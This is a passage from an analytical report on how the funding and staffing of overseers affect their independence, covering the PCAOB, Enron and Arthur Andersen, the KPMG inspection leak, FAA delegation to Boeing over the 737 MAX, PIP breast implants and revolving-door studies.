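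The profession said it had only suspended the funding, and an AICPA official soon reported that it was fully restored, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Renews Push for More Oversight of Auditors* (2000). The firms were divided, and PwC's chief executive, James Schiro, said his firm would pay its share and urged others to do the same, according to Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008).

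But the reviews never happened. In June 2000 the SEC and the five largest firms agreed on narrower reviews, again with the board in charge. The board asked the firms for documents in July 2001, but by mid-January 2002 it still did not have them and had failed to get the firms to sign a confidentiality agreement. Restoring the money did little good because the board had no legal power to demand documents.

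On January 17, 2002, the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new body to oversee auditors, which he had discussed privately with the AICPA and the largest firms. Three days later the Public Oversight Board voted unanimously to dissolve itself in protest. Bowsher (2002) complained to Pitt that nobody had consulted the board, although its job was to represent the public. Pitt replied that he had meant to strengthen the board and asked it to reconsider, according to Accountancy Age's *Audit board resigns amid rules shakeup* (2002). The board still closed on May 1.

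### Enron and Arthur Andersen

By then the profession was in a much larger scandal. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. In November 2001 Enron announced that it would correct four years of accounts that Andersen had approved. It went bankrupt the following month.

Another large firm, Deloitte & Touche, was less than a week from presenting the results of its peer review of Andersen when Enron made its announcement. Deloitte extended the review to Andersen's Houston office, which it had not previously selected, and examined how Andersen handled the kinds of transactions that Enron was correcting. It did not look at the Enron audit, because the profession's rules normally excluded audits that were the subject of lawsuits. Deloitte then gave Andersen's quality controls a clean report. The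 Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the result.

A separate committee was supposed to look into audits that had led to lawsuits. It did not meet the auditors and only occasionally saw their working papers, so the system was weakest on the audits outsiders would most want examined.

Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston office and to the partner in charge of the account. Documents released by a House committee in 2002 suggest that Enron had influence over Andersen. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account in March 2001 after Enron complained.

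This is better evidence of pressure than the size of the fees, but it does not show that consulting was to blame, because a $25 million audit fee would have been worth protecting by itself. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a panel appointed by the oversight board reported in 2000 that it had found no case in which other services had harmed an audit. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found no sign that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail. In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, Eisenberg and Macey (2004) found that Andersen's large clients had to correct their accounts about as often as comparable clients of the other big firms.

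In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The verdict did not settle whether Andersen had audited Enron properly. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but Andersen had long since stopped auditing.

Enron's collapse discredited peer review, because a clean report on Andersen's controls gave investors no information about its audit of Enron. The collapse proved less about consulting fees than many people assumed.

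### How the PCAOB works

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

1. The SEC appoints five members for five-year terms, after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Exactly two must be current or former certified public accountants.
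2. The board and the SEC spend most of a year on each budget. For 2026, the board described its plans in March 2025, received guidance from the SEC and submitted a preliminary budget. The SEC replied with a "passback" letter in November. The board voted in December and the SEC approved the result on January 22, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026).
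3. Listed companies and brokerage firms pay most of the cost through an annual accounting support fee. In 2026 companies owed $280.3 million and brokerage firms $25.7 million, according to Soyoung Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Companies with a higher market value pay more.
4. Inspectors visit firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and other firms that audit listed companies at least every three years. They choose which audits to examine, read the working papers and question the staff.
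5. The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits but does not name the companies. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm corrects them within a year.
6. The board can fine or bar firms and individual auditors. The fines pay for accounting students' scholarships, so the board has no financial reason to impose them.

The Public Oversight Board had recommended a fee on companies because it wanted the money "beyond the reach of the profession". Audit firms can no longer stop an inspection by refusing to pay for it. The companies that pay most of the fee are not inspected themselves, though they may prefer a cheaper overseer or an auditor that asks fewer questions.

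Sarbanes-Oxley did not change who pays for the audit itself.

| Type of check | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of a company's accounts | The company | The company's audit committee |
| Peer review of an audit firm, until 2002 | The audit firm | The audit firm |
| PCAOB inspection of an audit firm | Listed companies and brokerage firms | Nobody; the law assigns the PCAOB |

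The act gave the choice of auditor to a committee of directors from outside the company's management. That should make an auditor's future income depend less on the goodwill of the managers whose figures it checks, but the company can still change auditors. The Public Oversight Board had wanted companies to change audit firms every seven years and to keep the same firm in between unless the audit committee found good reason to dismiss it. Congress required only that the lead partner change every five years.

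The reform thus left companies paying their own auditors but added an inspector with compulsory funding to oversee those auditors. Inspections make it more likely that someone will notice a lenient audit, but they do much less to reduce the income an auditor may lose by being strict.

### Peer review and inspection compared

In their 2023 inspections, PCAOB inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits examined. In 2024 the figure fell to 39% overall and to 20% for the four largest firms. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so these rates do not describe audits in general. Accounts can also be correct even when the auditor gathered too little evidence about them.

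Peer reviewers found real differences between firms. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009) used data from a company that insured smaller audit firms and found that weaknesses noted in peer reviews helped predict which firms would face malpractice suits from clients. Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean peer review and lost them after a critical one. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found no such movement of clients after PCAOB inspections.

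On this measure, PCAOB inspections did worse than the profession's own peer reviews. One likely reason is that peer reviewers gave an overall verdict on a firm's quality controls, while the PCAOB gives no overall grade and withholds much of what it finds. The comparison is weak evidence about whether inspections improve audits, since an auditor may work harder for fear of an inspector even if clients ignore the published report.

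Evidence on the audits themselves is more favourable to the PCAOB. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the market for listed companies after Sarbanes-Oxley, and found that these tended to be the weaker ones. But the act changed many things at once, so inspection may not be the only cause. To isolate the effect of oversight, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that came under the new regime at slightly different times, depending on their auditor and financial year. Share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its audits came under PCAOB oversight, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

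Auditors of foreign companies that list shares in the United States must register with the PCAOB, but some governments, notably China's, refused for years to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and had clients whose accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began.

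Auditors who issue more warnings do not necessarily issue more accurate ones, and countries that admitted inspectors may have been tightening their own rules at the same time. Still, this comparison comes closer than the American studies to showing what inspection adds, because both groups audited companies that had to satisfy the same US market.

China admitted PCAOB inspectors in 2022. They examined eight audits at two firms, one on the mainland and one in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. The result gives some idea of what inspectors had been missing, though the sample was tiny and the PCAOB noted that first inspections in other countries had also found many faults.

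No study has randomly assigned firms to peer review or inspection. The research as a whole suggests that independent inspection improves audits, but it does not isolate the effect of who pays for the inspector. Unlike peer reviewers, PCAOB inspectors are also full-time staff with legal powers, and they have far more funding.

### The KPMG leak

An inspection works best when the firm does not know which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had done poorly in PCAOB inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information with him, including a list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years, KPMG received more lists through a second PCAOB employee who moved to the firm and a third who hoped for a job there.

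After KPMG had issued its opinions on the chosen audits, senior staff used the lists to have colleagues review and improve the working papers before the inspectors arrived. A KPMG partner reported the leak in early 2017, and the firm informed the authorities and dismissed several partners. In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

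The PCAOB's funding had nothing to do with the leak. KPMG could not cut the board's income, but it could offer the board's staff better-paid work. The PCAOB has to recruit people who understand large audits, and most of them have worked for a large audit firm or might want to. A secure budget may help by letting the board pay well enough to keep them.

The affair also supports the case for surprise inspections. KPMG's staff evidently thought inspectors would find fault with many of the audits as they stood, and that a few weeks' notice could change the result. The random re-measurements in Gujarat also depended on secrecy.

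### Dependence on politicians

The SEC has strong control over the PCAOB and has used it for political purposes from the beginning. In October 2002 the SEC's five commissioners split along party lines over the PCAOB's first chairman, according to PBS (2002). The two Democrats wanted John Biggs, a member of the old Public Oversight Board, whom they expected to be tougher on auditors. The three Republicans chose William Webster, a former FBI director. Webster resigned within weeks, after reports that he had led the audit committee of a company under investigation for fraud.

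At first the SEC could remove board members only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down this restriction in 2010 because the president could not easily remove SEC commissioners either, which left the president with too little control over the board. The SEC can now dismiss members at will. It replaced the whole board in 2017 under a Republican SEC chairman, and removed the board's chairman in 2021 under a Democratic SEC chairman.

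In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this provision did not qualify for the special procedure that lets budget measures pass by a simple majority, and the final act left it out. The SEC, which would have taken over inspecting auditors, lost about 15% of its staff during 2025, and its office that supervises accounting was among those that lost up to 40%.

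The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, then used the powers he already had, and the PCAOB's chair left at his request in July 2025. The SEC invited applications for all five seats before they were vacant, which the AICPA's chief executive took as a sign that the existing members would not last, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). A new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, was in office by June 2026. Kyle Hauptman took the fifth seat in August, according to Hagy's *PCAOB swears in new board member* (2026). By then, George Botic was the only remaining member who had voted on the 2026 budget.

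That budget was $362.1 million, down 9.4% from 2025. The accounting support fee fell by 18.4% to $306 million, and the board planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The chair's pay fell by 52%, from $672,676 to about $323,000, and other members' pay by 42%. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) described the fee as a tax on companies and brokerage firms, and control of the budget as a check on the board's power over auditors.

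There was a reasonable case for some of the cuts. Christina Ho, a departing board member, pointed out that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and that the board had underspent its budget by an average of more than 7% a year since 2018. The 2026 budget was only 3.7% below what the board expected to spend in 2025. But another member, Kara Stein, noted that Congress had let the board match private-sector pay so that it could regulate a complex profession. Francine McKenna, who writes about auditing, told CFO Dive that enforcement would suffer most from the cuts.

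Besides spending less, the new board has since changed direction. In June, Logothetis announced plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August, the board was about to close the office that represents investors' interests (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

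The board's proposed 2027 budget of $350 million would be about 12% below its 2025 budget and perhaps 7% below what it actually spent that year. Umesh reports that the accompanying five-year plan directs enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This focus saves money, but a careless audit often does no visible harm until years later, so a regulator that waits for damage loses much of the benefit of inspections.

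Calling these changes capture would require evidence that the industry deliberately brought them about. Elected governments are entitled to decide that an overseer costs too much, and voters can remove those governments. But audit firms no longer need to withhold money to weaken their overseer, because they or the companies they audit can try to persuade the politicians who control it. Any similar board that governments create to supervise auditors of AI developers would face the same risk.

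The Public Oversight Board had proposed a stronger safeguard in 2002, under which only a two-thirds vote of the new body's own members could remove one of them. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision probably rules that out for a body with the PCAOB's powers. Congress could still protect the PCAOB's funding, for example by fixing the fee for several years at a time, as it does for the FDA. The SEC could then replace the PCAOB's members but could not cut its budget each year.

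## Certification delegated to manufacturers and private bodies

Many of the people who approve American aircraft on the government's behalf work for the company that builds them. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, work for a body separate from the audit firms, even if some hope to join one of those firms.

### How the FAA delegates

The federal government has relied on private individuals to examine aircraft since at least 1927. It began appointing individual engineers and inspectors, called designees, in the 1940s, and authorizing whole companies in the 1950s. The FAA (2005) replaced several company programs with a single one, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). An authorized company sets up a unit of its own employees, who carry out tests and inspections for the FAA, decide whether parts of a design meet the agency's rules, and in some cases issue certificates.

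In its 2020 *Official Report of the Special Committee*, the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process counted 1,399 members in Boeing's unit, 1,004 in engineering and the rest in manufacturing. Boeing selects, pays and supervises these employees, but while they do delegated work they legally represent the FAA and are supposed to act independently of Boeing. The FAA can withdraw a company's authority at any time and for any reason.

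Only the FAA can grant an exemption from a rule, write special conditions for an unusual design, accept an alternative as equally safe, or approve unproven technology. For other work, FAA specialists look at the company's plans for each project and decide what to delegate. Each specialist reviews the unit's work in their own field every year, and the team carries out a detailed audit every two years.

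Fourteen of the 36 people and organizations that commented on the 2005 rule opposed it. One warned that FAA staff would end up overseeing companies' procedures instead of the engineering, and that safety would eventually suffer. The FAA replied that delegation would free its staff for the matters most critical to safety.

The FAA approves designs and finished aircraft separately. A type certificate confirms that a model's design meets the safety rules, and usually takes five to eight years to obtain. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. An inspector checking a finished aircraft may catch a badly fitted part but is unlikely to catch a design mistake, because the aircraft can match a flawed design.

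### The case for delegation

In 2020 the FAA's certification service had about 1,340 staff, while about 7,500 private designees worked on the agency's behalf. Between 2013 and 2017 the service issued 4,173 approvals for modifications to existing designs, 10,340 approvals for parts and 1,809 orders to correct unsafe conditions. The Special Committee concluded that without delegation or many more engineers, a backlog would hold up new designs, including some that would make flying safer. In 2012 and again in 2018, Congress told the FAA to delegate more.

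These figures show that the FAA could not take back all the work with its existing staff, but not that the manufacturer's employees have to do it. Congress could fund more FAA engineers from taxes or charge manufacturers for them, as it charges drug companies for reviewers, though the FAA would still have to find and keep people with the right expertise.

Defenders of delegation also point to the safety record. Deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, according to the Special Committee. The FAA expanded delegation during those years, so delegation is evidently compatible with very safe flying. But two major crashes made 1996 an unusually deadly year, and better training, technology and procedures also helped. The figures also leave out the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people on foreign airlines.

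### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The MAX is an update of a jet that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high and the aircraft might stall, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors. In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the jet crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in a similar way in March 2019.

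*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the aircraft's certification. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. An international panel commissioned by the FAA found that the agency had initially kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated that too.

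The Special Committee considers it normal for the FAA to delegate more as a project advances, because its specialists become more confident in the design. In this case, however, their confidence rested on incomplete information. The House staff found several occasions when Boeing's designated employees knew something important that the FAA did not:

- In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A designee approved a plan to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.
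- In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, a designee questioned what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments. Nobody passed the concern to the FAA.
- Several designees knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react much faster.
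- In 2017 a designee knew that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft.

This silence may have had causes other than pressure from Boeing. In some of these cases no rule specifically required designees to tell the FAA. Individual designees also used to deal regularly with a contact at the FAA, but under the ODA program Boeing managers handled much of the communication. This spared FAA specialists many routine questions but made them less likely to hear an engineer's doubts.

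The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The office also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence.

The House staff think FAA specialists would probably have recognized the danger if they had known all the details. This is plausible but uncertain, because the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 24 engineers, six of them senior, for about 1,500 designated employees. The FAA had also flown the aircraft with MCAS both working and switched off. The Special Committee was more favourable, finding that the FAA and Boeing had both tried in good faith to follow the rules. But it relied mainly on briefings and interviews, whereas the House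 staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records. The House investigation is therefore better evidence of what Boeing's employees knew, though neither inquiry could establish what a fully informed FAA would have done.

### Pressure on the people who approve the aircraft

Boeing surveyed its designated employees in November 2016, while they were certifying the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House staff's list of findings makes the stronger claim that 39% had "experienced" pressure. No matching survey exists from another manufacturer or from before the ODA program, so the figures cannot show whether the program increased the pressure. Still, the 39% figure is worrying because these employees sometimes have to overrule their employer.

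FAA employees felt pressure too. In a survey in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of employees across the FAA's wider safety organization replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But the House staff also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

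Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing also improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests during the agency's review of the MAX after the crashes. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Moving certification work from Boeing's employees to the FAA's would therefore remove Boeing's control over the reviewers' careers, but not its influence over the FAA.

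### The 2020 law and the expert panel

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of the failures. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical system, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The agency must also approve new members of the units at companies that make airliners.

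In 2022 the FAA required authorized companies to investigate and report any interference with designated employees. Those employees can now speak to FAA certification officials at any time without going through Boeing's managers.

The law also called for an outside review of safety culture. The 24 members of the FAA Expert Panel came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, manufacturers and other organizations, and conducted more than 250 interviews. In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Interviewees, including designated employees, doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

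Boeing had reorganized its unit by then, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But some remained, particularly through salaries and the ranking of employees for furloughs, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* describes employees who said they had not received an expected raise after voicing safety concerns. Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation. Interviews cannot establish why any of them missed a raise, but an engineer who believes it was for speaking up may keep quiet next time.

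The panel also found that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled designated employees' findings. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

After these changes, Boeing still pays its designated employees, so it can affect their careers in ways that are hard to trace to any one decision.

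### Certificates in alternating weeks

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. It returned part of this authority starting September 29, 2025 (FAA, 2025). Boeing and the FAA then issued the certificates in alternating weeks.

On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" whether the FAA or Boeing issued the airworthiness certificates. It restored Boeing's authority to issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA has also been easing the production limit it imposed on the MAX in 2024, from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

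Alternating weeks made this a better test than many regulators attempt, because both sides examined the same models during the same months and should have seen similar aircraft. If Boeing's employees had routinely ignored defects that FAA inspectors would have caught, the findings should have differed. The result is reasonable evidence that Boeing's employees can do ordinary final checks about as well as the FAA when they know the agency is watching.

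It says less about how they will behave later. Boeing knew it had to do well to regain its authority, which gave it an unusually strong reason to be careful. It also knew which weeks were the FAA's, so it could have prepared aircraft more thoroughly for those weeks or delayed a troublesome aircraft. There is no evidence that it did either, but secret or random assignment would have ruled out both.

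The FAA was also judging its own program. Returning the work to Boeing would free FAA inspectors for other tasks, so the agency had an interest in a favourable result. The FAA did not state in its announcement how many defects each side found, how serious they were, or how large a difference would have counted against Boeing.

Even with full figures, eight months would be too short to compare how well Boeing's staff and the FAA's catch rare defects. If each side certified 200 aircraft, and one aircraft in 1,000 reached the final check with a hidden and dangerous fault, each side would have about an 18% chance of seeing even one such aircraft. The results would probably look the same even if Boeing's staff missed every such fault and the FAA's caught them all.

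The manufacturer and the regulator can also miss the same fault. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. Boeing had delivered the aircraft the previous October, when the FAA was issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate itself. A final check by government inspectors evidently does not always catch a fault hidden behind the cabin wall.

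The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production, when they are easier to see. That could make aircraft safer even if Boeing's final checks become slightly less strict. To monitor those checks, the FAA could re-inspect a random sample of newly certified aircraft without telling Boeing in advance which ones, much as the colleges in Gujarat rechecked pollution readings.

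The comparison did not test the approval of designs. MCAS was part of the approved design, so both aircraft that crashed could have passed a perfect airworthiness inspection. The approval of a smaller model, the MAX-7, is more relevant. The FAA (2026) approved that design on August 3 after almost a decade of review. It performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots interact with the aircraft. Closer scrutiny does not fully explain the long wait, because Boeing also had to redesign a system that could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet.

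### Breast implants certified in Europe

The European Union gives much of the work of certifying medical devices to "notified bodies", most of them private companies that national governments have authorized. The manufacturer chooses a notified body, which can be in another EU country, and pays for the assessment. Unlike Boeing's designated employees, the assessors work for a separate firm, but that firm can lose the manufacturer as a client.

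Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland (a separate company from TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam) to assess the implants' design documents and PIP's quality control system. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. For much of that time, PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its documents, and employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

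French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received them. In 2013 a French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison.

PIP deceived its auditors, who might have missed the fraud even if a government had paid them to make the same announced visits, so the case does not prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it. But a firm that competes for clients has little reason to carry out surprise inspections that the law does not require and its rivals do not make. TÜV Rheinland's auditors did not know what was happening inside the factory, whereas Boeing's designated employees knew about problems but did not tell the FAA.

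Women with PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland because PIP had gone bankrupt. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But they had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation largely to national law.

Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim in 2017, but ruled in 2020 that a notified body could be liable to patients if it neglected its duties. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. These rulings increase what a careless notified body stands to lose, though they came more than a decade after doctors stopped using the implants.

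Stricter EU rules took effect in May 2021. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once a year. They must also make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test samples during it, and they must rotate their lead auditors. For certain high-risk implants, independent experts can also review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

The rules also make it harder to shop for a lenient assessor. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose whether another body has refused it. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, and can switch to another later.

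One surprise visit every five years is a fairly weak deterrent. If a notified body makes only this minimum number of visits and picks the date at random, a manufacturer that cheats for two of the five years has a 60% chance of avoiding a surprise visit while it cheats. Many older devices can stay on sale under certificates from the previous system until the end of 2027 or 2028. Manufacturers have complained about the cost and delay of getting new certificates, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules.

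## Regulators' dependence on industry expertise, data and staff

Even if taxes paid for every aircraft inspector and drug reviewer, their agencies would still depend on companies for information, technical standards and experienced staff. Supplying any of these can give companies influence over an agency they don't fund.

### How influence works without money

Information dependence arises when an overseer bases its verdict on facts that the firm collects. The firm can influence that verdict without falsifying anything, for example by choosing which tests to run. It can also keep quiet about a doubt that no rule requires it to report, as some of Boeing's designated staff did, and the overseer is unlikely to ask about a problem it doesn't know exists.

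Governments also adopt technical standards that industry committees write. The committee members usually understand the technology better than officials do, but their companies must pay to meet the standard. If the committee needs broad agreement, it may settle on a standard that its least prepared member will accept, which can leave the public poorly protected even if an agency enforces it strictly.

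Some overseers borrow staff from industry through secondments, which are temporary postings of employees from a firm to an overseer or from an overseer to a firm. An employee on loan from a firm knows current practice but expects to return to the firm.

Permanent officials may hope for a job in industry too. The earlier inequality, F > p × L, can describe this temptation if it is applied to the official instead of the agency. Let W be the extra pay that an industry job would bring, and q the amount by which leniency raises the official's chance of getting it. An official who cares only about money will be lenient when

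W × q > p × L,

where p and L are again the chance of exposure and the loss it would bring. If leniency makes a job worth an extra $300,000 ten percentage points more likely, it is worth $30,000 to the official.

People who study this "revolving door" disagree about whether q is positive, meaning that leniency raises an official's chance of a job offer. Firms may reward officials who went easy on them. But they may prefer to hire officials who have shown skill by being thorough and hard to fool. In that case q would be negative, and ambition would make officials stricter.

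### Offshore drilling before the 2010 spill

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a spill of more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, regulated offshore drilling.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up, reported in January 2011 that mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean were the immediate causes of the spill. It also found federal oversight inadequate. The government's expertise had not kept up with the industry's rapid move into deeper water. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said regulators were "consistently outmatched", according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011).

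An agency with more expertise might have filled gaps in the federal rules, which did not require a negative-pressure test or explain how to interpret one. This test checks whether the cement at the bottom of a well is holding back oil and gas. The crew ran one before the blowout and misread the result.

MMS relied heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is also the oil industry's main lobbying group. The commission thought its lobbying compromised API as a standard-setter, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. The commission said API's safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", in a passage quoted in Oil Change International's *API Is Compromised Says Deepwater Report*. The Interior Department based its own rules on these standards, so their weaknesses carried over into federal regulation.

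A dispute over safety management shows how far the Minerals Management Service (MMS) relied on industry expertise. The American Petroleum Institute (API) had published a voluntary recommended practice, RP 75, for companies' safety management programs. When MMS proposed to make parts of it compulsory, API and a group of offshore operators asked the agency to suspend the proposal, complaining that it had deleted clarifying details and changed the document's meaning. Because MMS had started from the industry's own text, the industry could criticize it for misunderstanding that text. API was still defending the request a week after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, in *Straight Talk about Safety Rules* (2010). In October 2010 the government made safety management programs compulsory by writing RP 75 into federal rules.

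API's objection had some merit, since a badly drafted rule could have disrupted programs that worked. The institute also had a point when it protested that the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*), because one blowout cannot show how often weak standards cause accidents.

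In addition to its problems with expertise, MMS collected the government's income from offshore leases and royalties. The commission said this gave the agency a built-in reason to promote drilling, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. An overseer can therefore have a financial conflict even when the money it collects goes to the public. After the spill, the Interior Department removed this conflict by separating revenue collection from safety regulation, but the new safety office still had to compete with oil companies for engineers. The commission wanted the government to pay enough to attract them.

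### Officials who leave for industry

Lawyers at the SEC often move to private law firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) examines 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for law firms. If those lawyers had been lenient to impress future employers, their cases should have had milder outcomes than those of colleagues who stayed.

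The opposite happened among lawyers who joined firms that specialized in SEC defence. Compared with joining a typical firm, joining one at the 75th percentile of specialization was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% greater likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% greater likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive. But enforcement was weaker on some measures when the departing lawyer worked in Washington or joined a firm that already employed many former SEC staff.

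These lawyers may have been more able, though that would not explain why only those who joined specialist firms got tougher results. The larger problem is that the study covers only what happens after the SEC files a case. A lawyer could help a future employer's client much more by never filing one. An investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation.

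Patent examiners are easier to study because the US Patent and Trademark Office assigns applications roughly at random among the examiners in each specialist unit. Many examiners leave for law firms that file patent applications, where they can earn considerably more. Tabakovic and Wollmann examined just over a million applications in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) and found that examiners who later became patent practitioners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents (a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points) to the firms that hired them than to other firms.

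An examiner might favour a firm out of admiration, without thinking of a job, and later join it for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this explanation and found that examiners were also about 5 percentage points more generous to firms that had not hired them but were in the same postal district as the firm that did. Examiners who left the patent office favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, but those who stayed did not. Examiners favoured their future employers most in years when firms were hiring many of them.

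These patents were also worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than comparable ones, as one would expect if examiners had lowered their standards. Together, these findings are strong evidence of leniency, though Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that leniency does not require an explicit deal. An examiner may only want to avoid offending a firm that might soon be hiring.

The SEC and patent results conflict less than they appear. deHaan and colleagues mainly asked whether departing lawyers were tougher on average, while Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether examiners treated particular firms better than others. An ambitious official could work hard on most cases to build a reputation and still be lenient with the firm they most want to join.

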